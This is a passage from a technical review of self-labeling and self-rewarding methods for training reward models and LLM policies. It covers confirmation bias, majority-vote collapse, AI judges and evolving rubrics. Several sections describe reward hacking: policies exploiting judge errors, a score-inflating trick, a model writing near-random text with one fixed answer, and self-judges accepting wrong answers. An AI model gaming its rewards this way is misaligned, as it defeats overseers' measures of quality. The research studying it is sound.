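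*Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) replaces single scores from a separate language model with ranges. It uses a small labeled set to determine how wide the ranges should be. When two responses' ranges overlap, the policy can learn less from the difference between them. But ranges calibrated on old outputs may be too narrow for new ones.

Other methods change how developers choose the labels. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) adjusts its filter according to whether the reward model is ready to separate good answers from bad ones or to distinguish similar answers. *ConsistRM* (2026) has a judge compare the same pair several times and combines these judgments with those from earlier training rounds. This should reduce random errors, but it won't reveal a mistake the judge makes every time, because the judgments will all agree.

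### Responses from unfamiliar models

In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of taking unlabeled responses from different language models than the labeled ones. Their reward models predict individual users' preferences from a few comparisons per user, often 50 or fewer, and a large shared pool of single responses.

Labeling single responses requires scores that mean the same thing for every prompt, which comparisons don't provide. Suppose the two responses to one prompt score 101 and 100, and the two responses to another score 1 and 0. Both rankings may be right, but a cutoff of 50 would label both responses to the first prompt good and both responses to the second bad. Xu and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pulls each labeled pair's average score toward zero:

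$$\left(\frac{R(s,a_w)+R(s,a_l)}{2}\right)^2.$$

With perfect centering, both pairs would score 0.5 and −0.5. For users whose comparisons were in the training data, pseudo-labels lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points without the penalty and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with the penalty.

Centering uses only labeled pairs, so scores may not stay centered for a changed policy's outputs. If policy training raised every new response's score by 2 without improving any of the responses, many more would pass a fixed cutoff. Pseudo-labels for pairs would stay the same, because they depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores.

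For the test with unfamiliar models, Xu and colleagues flipped 20% of the human-style labels, which simulated users had supplied, to leave room for improvement. The labeled responses came from six language models. They then replaced part or all of the unlabeled pool with responses from two other models:

| Share of unlabeled responses from the other models | Gain in accuracy from pseudo-labels |
|---|---|
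| 0% | 3.2 points |
| 50% | 2.1 points |
| 100% | 0.7 points |

Pseudo-labels still helped when every unlabeled response came from one of two unfamiliar models, but the gain was about four-fifths smaller. The test data stayed the same, so the results don't show how accurate the reward model became on the unfamiliar models' responses. Policy drift is probably a harder test, because the policy is trained to get high scores from the reward model, unlike these two models.

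## Why does self-labeling entrench mistakes?

The Bradley–Terry loss shows how confirmation bias begins with a single wrongly ranked pair.

### What one pseudo-label does

Let $g = R(s,a_1) - R(s,a_0)$ be the score gap for a pair, and let $p = \sigma(g)$ be the predicted probability that people prefer $a_1$. Training uses a target $t$, which is 1 if the label favors $a_1$ and 0 if it favors $a_0$. The loss, and the force with which training pushes the gap upward, are

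$$\ell(g) = -t\log p - (1-t)\log(1-p), \qquad -\frac{d\ell}{dg} = t - p.$$

A pseudo-label always pushes the gap further from zero, because $t=1$ when the gap is positive and $t=0$ when it is negative, whereas a human label can push the gap either way. Suppose people prefer $a_0$, but the gap is 1, so the reward model gives $a_1$ a 73% chance of being preferred. A human label would push the gap down with a force of 0.73, while the pseudo-label pushes it up with a force of 0.27. If training continues until the gap reaches 3, the reward model will be 95% confident in the wrong response.

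A developer could use the predicted probability itself, called a soft label, as the target. But then $t = p$ and the force is zero. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) prove more generally, in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, that a model's current parameters already minimize the loss on its own soft labels, so training on those labels doesn't change the parameters.

Wider gaps between reward scores are an improvement if the reward model was underconfident. In experiments by He and colleagues, Gemma was right more often before self-training than its predicted probabilities implied, so it was underconfident. Pseudo-labels alone are not enough to tell whether a reward model is underconfident or overconfident.

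Training on other pairs can still correct a wrong ranking. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point to the longer response and 0.5 points to a response that cites a real source, while people care only about the source. It wrongly ranks a long response without a source above a short one with a source. If we then add unlabeled pairs in which both responses have the same length and only one cites a source, the reward model labels them correctly, and training on them raises the points it gives for a source. Once a source earns more than 1 point, the model ranks the original pair correctly too. But if the added pairs differ only in length, training raises the points for length instead, and the mistake gets worse.

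### Errors in the same direction

A confidence threshold doesn't filter out mistakes that the model is confident about. Suppose a reward model that favors length is more than 80% confident on 300 of 1,000 new pairs, but right on only 55% of those. An 80% threshold keeps all 300, including 135 with wrong labels. If the confidence comes from length, all 300 labels favor the longer response. People would have chosen the longer response 165 times and the shorter one 135 times, a margin of 30. The pseudo-labels favor the longer response by 300, so they exaggerate the preference for length tenfold.

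Random errors do much less damage. If the 135 errors had nothing to do with length, about half would favor the longer response and half the shorter one, with a typical imbalance of about 12. With ten times as many pairs, that imbalance would grow only to about 37, while the length-favoring reward model would make 1,350 errors that all favor the longer response.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared random and systematic label errors on math problems with known answers. They changed some of the correctness labels and measured the cosine between the resulting policy update and the update from correct labels. After a correction for sampling noise, a cosine of 1 means that the two updates point in the same direction. With 20% of the labels flipped at random, the cosine was 1.01, which is 1 within error. When they instead changed 20% by marking the longest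 correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers right, it fell to 0.29. At 31% it was −0.13, so training would have moved the policy slightly away from correct answers. These are updates to a policy, but the same arithmetic applies to a reward model, which also adds up the effects of many labels on shared parameters.

He and colleagues found that self-training made PairRM worse than chance on difficult chat questions, which length may also explain. They attribute such drops to the benchmark, which tends to reward long answers on ordinary chat questions and short ones on difficult questions. A small model that learns to prefer long answers therefore improves on the ordinary questions but gets worse on the difficult ones. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved on both, so a larger model may be able to learn when length matters.

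### Confirmation bias in image classifiers

In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. They hid most of the labels and used the network's own predictions in their place. The network's certainty about its wrong predictions rose sharply during training.

They tested two remedies. The first, mixup, trains the network on blends of two images whose labels are blended in the same proportions, such as 70% cat and 30% truck, which discourages extreme confidence. The second puts a minimum number of labeled images in each batch of 100. With only 500 labels in total, a batch would otherwise contain about one.

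| Training method | Error with 500 labels | Error with 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labeling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 labeled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

The remedies matter most when labels are scarce, and their effect depends on the training settings and the network architecture. Raising the minimum from 16 to 64 labeled images per batch increased the error with 500 labels from 13.7% to 19.4%. A different network architecture had an error of 29.5% with both remedies. Adding a little dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced that to 14.1%, but adding more raised it to 30.6%.

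Arazo and colleagues used soft labels, although in theory training a network on its own soft predictions doesn't change it. Their method also rewards certainty, and it updates the labels only once per pass through the data and trains on altered images, so the targets don't simply equal the current predictions.

### When small steps are safe

In these image experiments, labeled and unlabeled data came from the same source. Kumar and colleagues studied data that changes over time. Their method, gradual self-training, starts with a classifier trained on labeled data from the first stage. At each later stage, the classifier labels the new data and a new classifier trains on those labels. If the data changes only a little between stages, most of the labels should be right.

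The theory requires that at every stage some linear classifier separates nearly all items by a margin $\gamma$, the distance between the items and the decision boundary. Between stages, no item may move further than $\rho$, which must be less than $\gamma$, and the share of each class must stay the same. The loss is 0 for an item on the correct side with the full margin, rises to 1 at the boundary and stays at 1 on the wrong side. One step of self-training then gives

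$$L_{\text{new}} \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-\rho/\gamma}\,L_{\text{old}} + \alpha^* + \text{sampling error},$$

where $\alpha^*$ is the loss of the best classifier at the new stage.

The fraction comes from counting wrong pseudo-labels. An item can get a wrong label only if it was on the wrong side of the boundary or within $\rho$ of it, and such an item had an old loss of at least $1-\rho/\gamma$. The share of wrong labels is therefore at most $L_{\text{old}}/(1-\rho/\gamma)$. The factor of 2 appears because each wrong label can raise the best classifier's measured loss on that item by up to 1 and lower a bad classifier's by up to 1.

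If the old loss is zero, the classes are separable and unlabeled data are unlimited, the loss stays at zero through any number of steps. Otherwise, the loss can multiply at each step. When each step is half the margin, the factor is 4, so a loss of 1% could grow to 4%, 16% and then 64%, even without the bound's other two terms. Smaller steps help only up to a point, because the factor never falls below 2. Even at a factor of 2, seven steps raise the bound from 1% to 128%, which is too high to guarantee anything.

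Kumar and colleagues also construct a worst case in which the loss doubles every two steps until it reaches 50%, even with unlimited unlabeled data. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) improves on their analysis of the method. When the data don't change, the loss grows at most linearly, from 1% to no more than 8% after seven rounds.

In practice, gradual self-training can work well. Kumar and colleagues trained a network to classify yearbook portraits by gender, using labeled photographs from 1905 to 1935. Without self-training, its accuracy on photographs from 1969 to 1973 was 75.3%. Self-training directly on the late photographs raised this to 76.9%, while self-training gradually through the intervening years raised it to 83.8%. For handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, accuracy was 31.9% without self-training, 33.0% with direct self-training and 87.9% with gradual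 self-training.

The method needs hard labels and regularization, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data. In a separate run on the rotated digits, accuracy was 83.8% with both, 45.8% without regularization and 44.1% with soft labels. Adding more unlabeled data did little to make up for missing regularization.

### Does policy drift count as gradual?

Drift seems to suit this method because each policy update is small. Comparisons can meet the condition on class shares, since each pair can appear in both orders, but the condition on how far items may move is harder to meet.

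Some drift satisfies this condition, such as answers that get slightly longer at each checkpoint. But policy training also changes how often the policy gives each kind of response. If invented sources appear in 1% of responses at one checkpoint and 6% at the next, the overall distribution has changed little, but 5% of the responses have been replaced by quite different ones. Kumar and colleagues tested this kind of change with the digits by replacing another 5% of the nearly upright images with images rotated by 55 to 60 degrees in each of 20 stages. Gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy, compared with 33.0% for going directly to the final stage. A small KL divergence between checkpoints therefore doesn't ensure that gradual self-training will work.

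Policy drift also differs from aging photographs in its cause. Policy training favors responses with high scores, and some of those scores are high by mistake. Write the score as $R = Q + \varepsilon$, where $Q$ is true quality and $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's error. Suppose a small update multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\eta R}$. The average error among the policy's responses then changes by about

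$$\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon, R) = \eta\,\big[\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon) + \mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon, Q)\big].$$

If errors are unrelated to quality, the last term is zero and the average error rises whenever errors vary between responses. A change unrelated to the errors, like the shift in photographic style between 1905 and 1973, would leave the average error about the same.

Suppose 1% of responses use a trick that adds 2 points to their score without improving their quality, and that responses without it are slightly better but otherwise similar. If each round of policy training multiplies the odds of the trick by 2.7, it will appear in 60% of responses after five rounds. The share of pairs in which only one response uses it will rise from 2% to 48%. The reward model ranks every one of these pairs wrongly with 88% confidence, so they all pass a confidence threshold of 0.8. Training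 the reward model on its own labels for these pairs widens the 2-point gap, which makes the trick spread faster in the next round.

The bound for gradual self-training holds even for adversarial changes, provided no item moves too far. Selection for errors therefore doesn't violate the bound, but it makes outcomes near the worst case more likely. The survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues describes a similar process, in which strong optimization pushes policies toward outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered.

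### Training on votes and confidence

In the clearest experiments on collapse, the policy answers a math or science problem many times and gets a reward for each answer that matches the most common one. This is self-labeling without a reward model, and researchers can check the results against each problem's known answer.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter math model this way, with 32 answers per problem. On two of three training sets, it did about as well on new problems as a model trained with correct answers. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 competition problems, its accuracy at first rose as fast as with correct answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about twice the original model's accuracy and 75% of the final accuracy reached with correct answers. Accuracy then collapsed, while the model trained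 with correct answers kept improving.

As accuracy fell, the reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. The policy had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earns the maximum reward because identical answers always agree. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single problem, a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

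Other groups have found the same pattern. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved at first when trained on majority votes on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps. Only models with extra mathematical pretraining improved without collapsing. Rewarding the policy for its own confidence led to collapse in every setting. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards based on votes or confidence, and performance rose and then fell under all of them. It concludes that these rewards make the answers a model already tends to give more likely, and that the timing of the collapse depends more on the original model than on the training settings.

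Well before any collapse, a policy's answers can agree more without becoming more accurate. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model's answers came to agree much faster when it was trained on majority votes than on correct labels, but its accuracy didn't improve to match.

The early gains occur even though a vote can't correct its own mistakes. Wilson and colleagues found that, in large batches, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that problem, with nearly all of the change coming from other problems. In their first batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, yet the update made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. This happened because wrong votes on different problems pushed the model in unrelated directions and mostly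 canceled out, while correct votes had a direction in common.

The benefit also extended to problems outside the training set. After 20 steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of the 66 hard test problems that the original model's majority had gotten wrong, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. But training with correct labels still worked better than training with votes. On a standard set of 500 test problems, it raised the majority answer's accuracy from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for votes.

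We would expect the policy to collapse once its errors stop canceling. When it gives the same answer to every problem, all its wrong votes are for that answer. Wilson and colleagues' runs were too short to confirm this, but over nine steps the errors already accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

Reward models probably have less of this protection, because a preference for length or confidence affects every prompt. Wilson and colleagues also tested an existing reward model on the original policy's math answers. The average cosine between its errors on different problems was 0.054, compared with 0.0003 for majority votes. The update it produced still had a cosine of 0.98 with the correct update, so the shared errors did little harm at the start. They could do more harm later if policy training makes the responses that trigger them more common.

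### Remedies

Mixing human labels into every batch limits confirmation bias, but the proportions matter. Suppose that for one kind of pair the reward model has a gap of $g$ in the wrong direction. Training uses $m$ pseudo-labels, which push the gap wider, and $h$ correct human labels, which push it back. The forces are equal when $m(1-p) = hp$, or

$$e^{g} = \frac{m}{h}.$$

With 400 pseudo-labels and 20 human labels, the gap settles at 3.0, or 95% confidence in the wrong response. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the pseudo-labels drop out once the gap falls below 1.4, and the human labels can then correct the ranking. Getting the gap that low takes more than 100 human labels, one for every four pseudo-labels. Using each of the 20 labels six times might be enough, which helps explain why a minimum number per batch worked for Arazo and colleagues. According to *An analysis of over-sampling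 labeled data in semi-supervised learning with FixMatch*, this repetition helps most early in training, but some true labels are still important later to keep errors from accumulating. However, if the human labels come only from the old policy, $h$ may be zero for a new kind of response, and repeating them won't change that.

A separate labeler breaks the feedback loop because the model in training can no longer change its own labels. Shafayat and colleagues took majority votes from the original model and kept them fixed. Training was much more stable than with updated votes and about as successful. Wilson and colleagues, however, found that labels from the frozen model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced much less of the improvement that correct labels would have given. *Co-rewarding* (2025) instead takes labels for each question from answers to a reworded version. Its voting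 accuracy stayed stable on three Qwen models, while the accuracy of ordinary majority voting fell sharply. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that such safeguards reduce confirmation bias but still tie the reward to the model's own answers. A fixed labeler also keeps any mistakes it started with, and a policy can learn to exploit them.

Recalibration adjusts the reward model's confidence to match its accuracy on new outputs. In the length example, checking 100 confident pairs against human judgments would show an accuracy of about 55%, with a standard error of 5 points, which is clearly below the predicted 80%. Dividing every score gap by 7 would lower 80% confidence to 55%, and almost no pairs would then pass the threshold. This stops the bad labels but leaves every ranking unchanged, so the reward model still favors longer outputs.

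Making the task easier can delay collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the third of the competition problems with the strongest majorities, which can be selected without knowing the correct answers, accuracy kept improving through three passes over the data. Small training sets also seem safer. Training on 30 AIME problems did not cause collapse, and He, Zuo and colleagues report that training on small sets can avoid collapse even when every initial majority answer is wrong.

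Early stopping has the strongest evidence among these remedies, but it needs some correct answers. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the competition problems, about 170, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets was also close to its best then. For a reward model, the held-out comparisons would have to come from the current policy. In the example of the trick that adds 2 points, a reward model could be 98% accurate on old comparisons but at most 52% on new ones.

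## How do self-rewarding and AI-feedback systems compare?

AI feedback consists of preference labels or scores from a language model, called the judge, instead of a person. A developer can get it for any output at any point in training, including the policy's latest responses. Getting correct labels is harder, and depends on where the judge's information about quality comes from. The source can be the pretraining of a separate judge, the policy itself, results that a program can check, or a model that analyzes recent outputs and rewrites the grading rules.

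### A fixed judge with written principles

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how researchers trained an assistant to be less harmful without human labels for harm. They wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and a language model used it to give feedback on responses. The researchers trained a reward model on this feedback and kept that model fixed during reinforcement learning. One motive was speed, because developers who change their objective can edit the principles instead of collecting new human labels.

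*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 2023 comparison found AI feedback and human feedback worked about equally well. The comparison also tried having the AI judge score every response during policy training, which avoids an outdated reward model but took a lot of compute.

The best argument for AI feedback is that a pretrained judge can draw on information that the preference data don't contain. If the policy starts to invent sources and no old comparison includes an invented source, reweighting those comparisons can't help. But a judge pretrained on many texts in the field may detect that a cited book doesn't exist, and a developer can prompt it to check. A reward model usually starts from a pretrained language model too, but its training ties the score to whatever separated good from bad responses in the old data. A prompted judge can apply a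 new criterion as soon as a developer adds it to the prompt.

It can be difficult to draw out what a model knows about which answers people prefer. Yuan and colleagues tested a model trained to answer prompts but not to judge answers. It ordered 65.1% of pairs the way people did with one grading prompt, but only 26.6% with another.

The main objection to AI feedback, from Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking, is that it trains the policy toward one model's approximation of human values. The policy therefore inherits that model's blind spots and can learn to produce whatever it scores highly. If the judge is fixed, its errors remain uncorrected as the policy exploits them. Raychev and colleagues saw this overoptimization in story-writing policies that they trained against language-model judges.

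### One round of self-rewarding

Yuan and colleagues used a single model as both policy and judge. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, they had a model score responses that people had already ranked, and kept the scores that put the responses in the same order. Each round then went as follows:

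1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts in the style of the human ones.
2. The policy writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The policy scores each response out of 5, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the average is the final score.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.
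5. Direct preference optimization trains the policy on these pairs, and the new policy begins the next round.

The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. Its average response length also more than doubled, which may account for part of the rise. In the researchers' own blind comparison of responses to 50 prompts, later versions also beat the starting model by wider margins.

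Most of the same model's improvement at judging came from training on human-ranked examples, which raised its agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7% of pairs. Two rounds of self-rewarding added another 3 points, bringing agreement to 81.7%. The test set seems to have held only about 500 pairs, which gives a standard error of nearly 2 points, so chance could explain some of that 3-point gain. People also wrote the test responses, so the result doesn't show how well the model judged its own latest outputs.

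Mathematics and logical reasoning improved least. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to improve results in mathematics by having the model judge each reasoning step separately.

### Why the gains level off

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the procedure with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a correction that favored shorter responses among those with similar scores. Over four rounds, self-rewarding gave length-adjusted win rates of 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5%, so the last round added only 0.6 percentage points.

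The researchers thought the policy had improved but its judging had not, so they gave the model a third role as a "meta-judge" that compares two of its own judgments of the same response and picks the better one. Also training on these choices raised the final win rate to 39.4%.

However, the meta-judge soon developed a bias. When two judgments gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on those choices inflated the judge's scores. Its average score for the original model's responses rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, although that model had not changed. With nearly every score close to the maximum, the judge could no longer separate good responses from better ones, and the researchers stopped training it after two rounds. The judge's agreement with human rankings rose at first but didn't keep rising.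 The researchers suggest this was because the policy's responses had become too different from the human-written ones in the test.

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for the slowdown. As the policy improves, its worst responses improve along with its best. Over four rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank ninefold, according to an outside judge. The training update depends on the difference between the two responses, and the researchers prove that the update vanishes as the responses' internal features become the same.

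A smaller difference also makes the labels less accurate. Suppose the two responses in a pair differ by 0.9 points in true quality, and the judge's error on each response has a standard deviation of 0.5. The judge then picks the better response 90% of the time. If the difference falls to 0.1, the judge does so only 56% of the time.

The remedy uses the original model's responses as the rejected ones when they score lower, and responses from a temporary, further-trained copy of the policy as the chosen ones when they score higher. With about the same compute, this gave a win rate of 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding. The gain is large, but the outside evaluator was again a language model. The policy also learns from comparisons with the original model's responses to avoid that model's mistakes, which the policy may no longer be making after many rounds.

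### When the judge shares the policy's mistakes

A policy that judges itself can easily strengthen its own errors, as a reward model can when it trains on its own labels. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to favor their own outputs and that self-rewarding amplifies this preference. A model also judges less accurately on questions it needs help with. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a judge picked the better of two revised answers 87.7% of the time on questions where it could repair a flawed answer without help, and 72.2% of the time on questions where it needed a user's feedback to do so.

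Some methods skip the grading prompt and use the policy's own probability for a response as the reward. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for using the logarithm of that probability. Like a majority vote, this reward favors the policy's most likely answer even when that answer is wrong. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that rewards based on confidence give too much credit to confident mistakes, and that the effect compounds during training. The paper proposes combining rewards from several different models.

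Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, try to identify the unreliable labels. Their method has both the current model and the one from the previous round rank the same responses. It turns the agreement between the two rankings into a number $C$ and trains on the loss

$$C\,\ell(\text{current ranking}) + (1-C)\,\ell(\text{reversed ranking}).$$

With $C = 0.9$, training stops widening the score gap at 2.2, which corresponds to 90% confidence, so the method avoids forcing a strong preference between two responses of similar quality. But two successive versions of one model are hardly independent judges. If both favor longer responses, they will agree, $C$ will be close to 1, and the correction will disappear when it is most needed. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) looks for consistency among several ways of deriving a reward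 from the same model, so it has the same weakness.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in *DCRL*, copying the policy's weights into the judge after every pass through the data. They argue that the judge should gain from whatever the policy has learned, and they report that a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed a 32-billion-parameter baseline on reasoning tasks. Their theorem states that the difference between the judge and the policy stays within a fixed limit. This doesn't limit the judge's error, because a judge identical to the policy would stay within that limit while sharing all the policy's mistakes.

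In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, and train to prefer the ones it had accepted. The required answer format suppressed the model's reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. During training, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's acceptance rate didn't inflate.

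If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $r$ the share of right answers that it rejects, then

$$\text{acceptance rate} - \text{accuracy} = (1-a)f - ar \;\le\; 1-a.$$

The risk that the judge overestimates a policy's accuracy is greatest on tasks that the policy does badly. If the policy is right 20% of the time, the overestimate can be as large as 80 percentage points, and in this experiment it reached 74. When Zhou let the model reason, its starting accuracy was 84% and the overestimate after training was only 9 points.

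Using judges from other model families didn't solve the problem. A Llama model and a Gemma model that were not used in training also became more likely to accept the wrong answers. When an answer had to be accepted by Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges, the share of wrong answers that passed still rose from 44% before training to 55% after. The three model families make some of the same mistakes as judges, and training pushed the policy toward answers that exploit them.

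Making the judge give its own answer before it used the policy's did help. It cut the share of wrong answers the judge accepted from 72% to 1%, and when this method provided the reward during training, the share stayed at zero. Merely telling the judge to recompute the answer left the share at 72%, because its solution tended to follow the policy's. The method depends on comparing two final answers, so it doesn't work for essays. Two good essays on the same subject can have hardly a sentence in common.

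### A judge that learns from checkable outcomes

In some tasks, we can check whether the policy succeeded, such as whether a program passes its tests or a character in a text game finds an object. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses these results to keep updating the judge as the policy changes.

The policy attempts a task in many steps, and the outcome $O$ is 1 for success and −1 for failure. The judge votes three times on each step, giving 1 if the step seems useful and −1 if it doesn't. If $S_j$ is vote number $j$, the reward for the step is

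$$R = O + \frac{\lambda}{3}\,(S_1+S_2+S_3),$$

and the judge's reward for vote $j$ is $R \times S_j$. The weight $\lambda$, normally 1, sets how much the votes count against the outcome.

Suppose the attempt fails, but two of the three votes approve of a step. With $\lambda = 1$, the step's reward is −1 + 1/3 = −2/3. The approving votes lose 2/3 and the disapproving vote gains 2/3, so the judge learns to be more critical of such steps. With $\lambda = 4$, the reward would be −1 + 4/3 = 1/3, and the judge would learn to approve such steps more often despite the failure. In a test, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 4 in the judge's reward made the judge better at assessing single steps (from 55.5% to 57.4%) but worse at predicting outcomes (from 62.4% to 60.2%).

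The researchers also rewrote tasks that the policy nearly always passed or failed, because a judge that sees only successes or only failures learns a lopsided standard. They added the parts of the system one at a time:

| Training | Success in a text game | Success at computer tasks | Judge's accuracy on steps in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 40.4% | 47.0% |
| Policy only, with a fixed judge | 51.1% | 48.3% | 47.0% |
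| Policy and judge | 55.6% | 49.6% | 52.4% |
| Policy, judge and tasks | 60.2% | 52.1% | 56.4% |

A fixed judge combined with real outcomes produced more than half of the policy's improvement. Updating the judge added 4.5 points in the game and 1.3 on the computer tasks. The last column measures agreement with a stronger model's labels, so it isn't entirely independent evidence. Training on the updated judge's votes alone worked better than training on outcomes alone. The judge had learned something from outcomes that it could apply to individual steps.

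The guarantee behind the method is weaker than it looks. Let $\mu$ be the probability that the judge approves of a step from a successful attempt plus the probability that it disapproves of one from a failed attempt. If $\mu$ is above 1, then with $m$ votes per step the judge gives the successful attempt's step the higher average score with probability at least

$$1 - e^{-m(\mu-1)^2/4}.$$

For a judge with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, this is 90% with 100 votes but only 7% with the three votes that the researchers used. The update also compares the votes on a step with one another, so if all three are the same, the judge learns nothing from that step, even when they are all wrong. Only what the judge learns elsewhere can correct a confident mistake.

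*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to score each step of a search for facts so that the scores add up to the outcome, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The judge writes a short rubric, or list of grading criteria, for each step and scores the step against it. As the policy trains, the judge trains on the same attempts. On questions that require combining several documents, this method got the most answers exactly right in all six settings tested. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on one dataset, 42.8% of answers were exactly right, compared with 38.0% when three fixed criteria replaced the rubrics. However, the judge can meet its target while crediting the wrong step, because scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 fit a correct answer as well as 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

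Outcome-based updating comes closest to solving drift, because each new batch of outputs provides new evidence about quality. But it works only where results can be checked, and neither group tested whether a judge trained this way also gets better at assessing advice or prose.

### Rubrics that change with the policy

For open-ended tasks, several groups in 2026 kept the judge fixed and changed the rubric it applies. A fixed rubric can stop being useful when every response satisfies it. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote both responses and rubrics, switching between the two on a fixed schedule. By step 1,000, the judge gave all responses the same score on 44% of prompts, up from about 30% earlier, and the policy learns nothing from such prompts.

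Their own method, RACE, updates the rubrics only when they seem to be at fault. If the responses to a prompt are nearly identical, equal scores are reasonable and the method ignores the prompt. If the responses differ but their scores don't, it saves the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Once high, nearly equal scores have become common, policy training pauses and the model practices writing rubrics for the saved pairs. If the old rubric gave the pair a score difference of $m_{\text{old}}$ and a new one gives $m_{\text{new}}$, the reward for the new rubric is

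$$\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)}, \quad \text{limited to the range from } -1 \text{ to } 1.$$

This reward favors rubrics that widen the gap between the two scores in the old direction and penalizes those that reverse the order. But the method saved the pair because the old rubric could barely separate the responses. If the old scores differed by 0.01, their order may be little better than chance, and the reward penalizes a new rubric that corrects it. When the old scores were equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule chose the order. The method can strengthen a weak preference, but this reward doesn't measure whether the preference was right.

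RACE still worked fairly well, averaging 73.0 on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, compared with 71.3 for the best method with a fixed schedule. Most of these tests have known answers, so the improvement doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. The rubrics also became more accurate on a standard benchmark for reward models, at 49.2% against 46.0%. Presumably even weak orderings were right more often than wrong, and the model could use its general knowledge to write more specific criteria.

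### An agent that revises the whole reward system

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents the criteria, the way each one is scored and the way the scores are combined as a single program that a language-model agent can edit. It does this because changing the criteria alone may not be enough. Suppose the policy begins to add made-up statistics to its essays. A developer could add a criterion for factual support, but if the final reward is an average over many qualities, such an essay may still score well. A rule that deducts points for each unsupported statistic would work better.

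Every five steps of policy training, the agent reads recent responses and their scoring records. It looks for three kinds of failure: responses with high rewards that their quality doesn't justify, new kinds of response that the rules don't cover, and scores that no longer separate good responses from bad. If it finds a clear problem, it writes several candidate revisions of the rules. The system then rescores the same responses with the current rules and with each candidate. It keeps the candidate that best fixes the problem without disturbing scores that were already sound, or keeps the current rules if no candidate is better.

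Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on writing and on roleplay, and averaged the scores of three language-model judges on a scale of 100:

| Reward system | Writing | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Starting rubric, never changed | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| Agent may change only the criteria | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| Final system, used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| Full EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 |

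The revised system scored 2.107 points higher than the untrained model on writing and 4.767 points higher on roleplay. On writing, about two-thirds of the gain came from training against the starting rubric, and the revisions added only 0.7 points. On roleplay, training against the fixed rubric made the policy slightly worse, so the whole gain came from the revisions.

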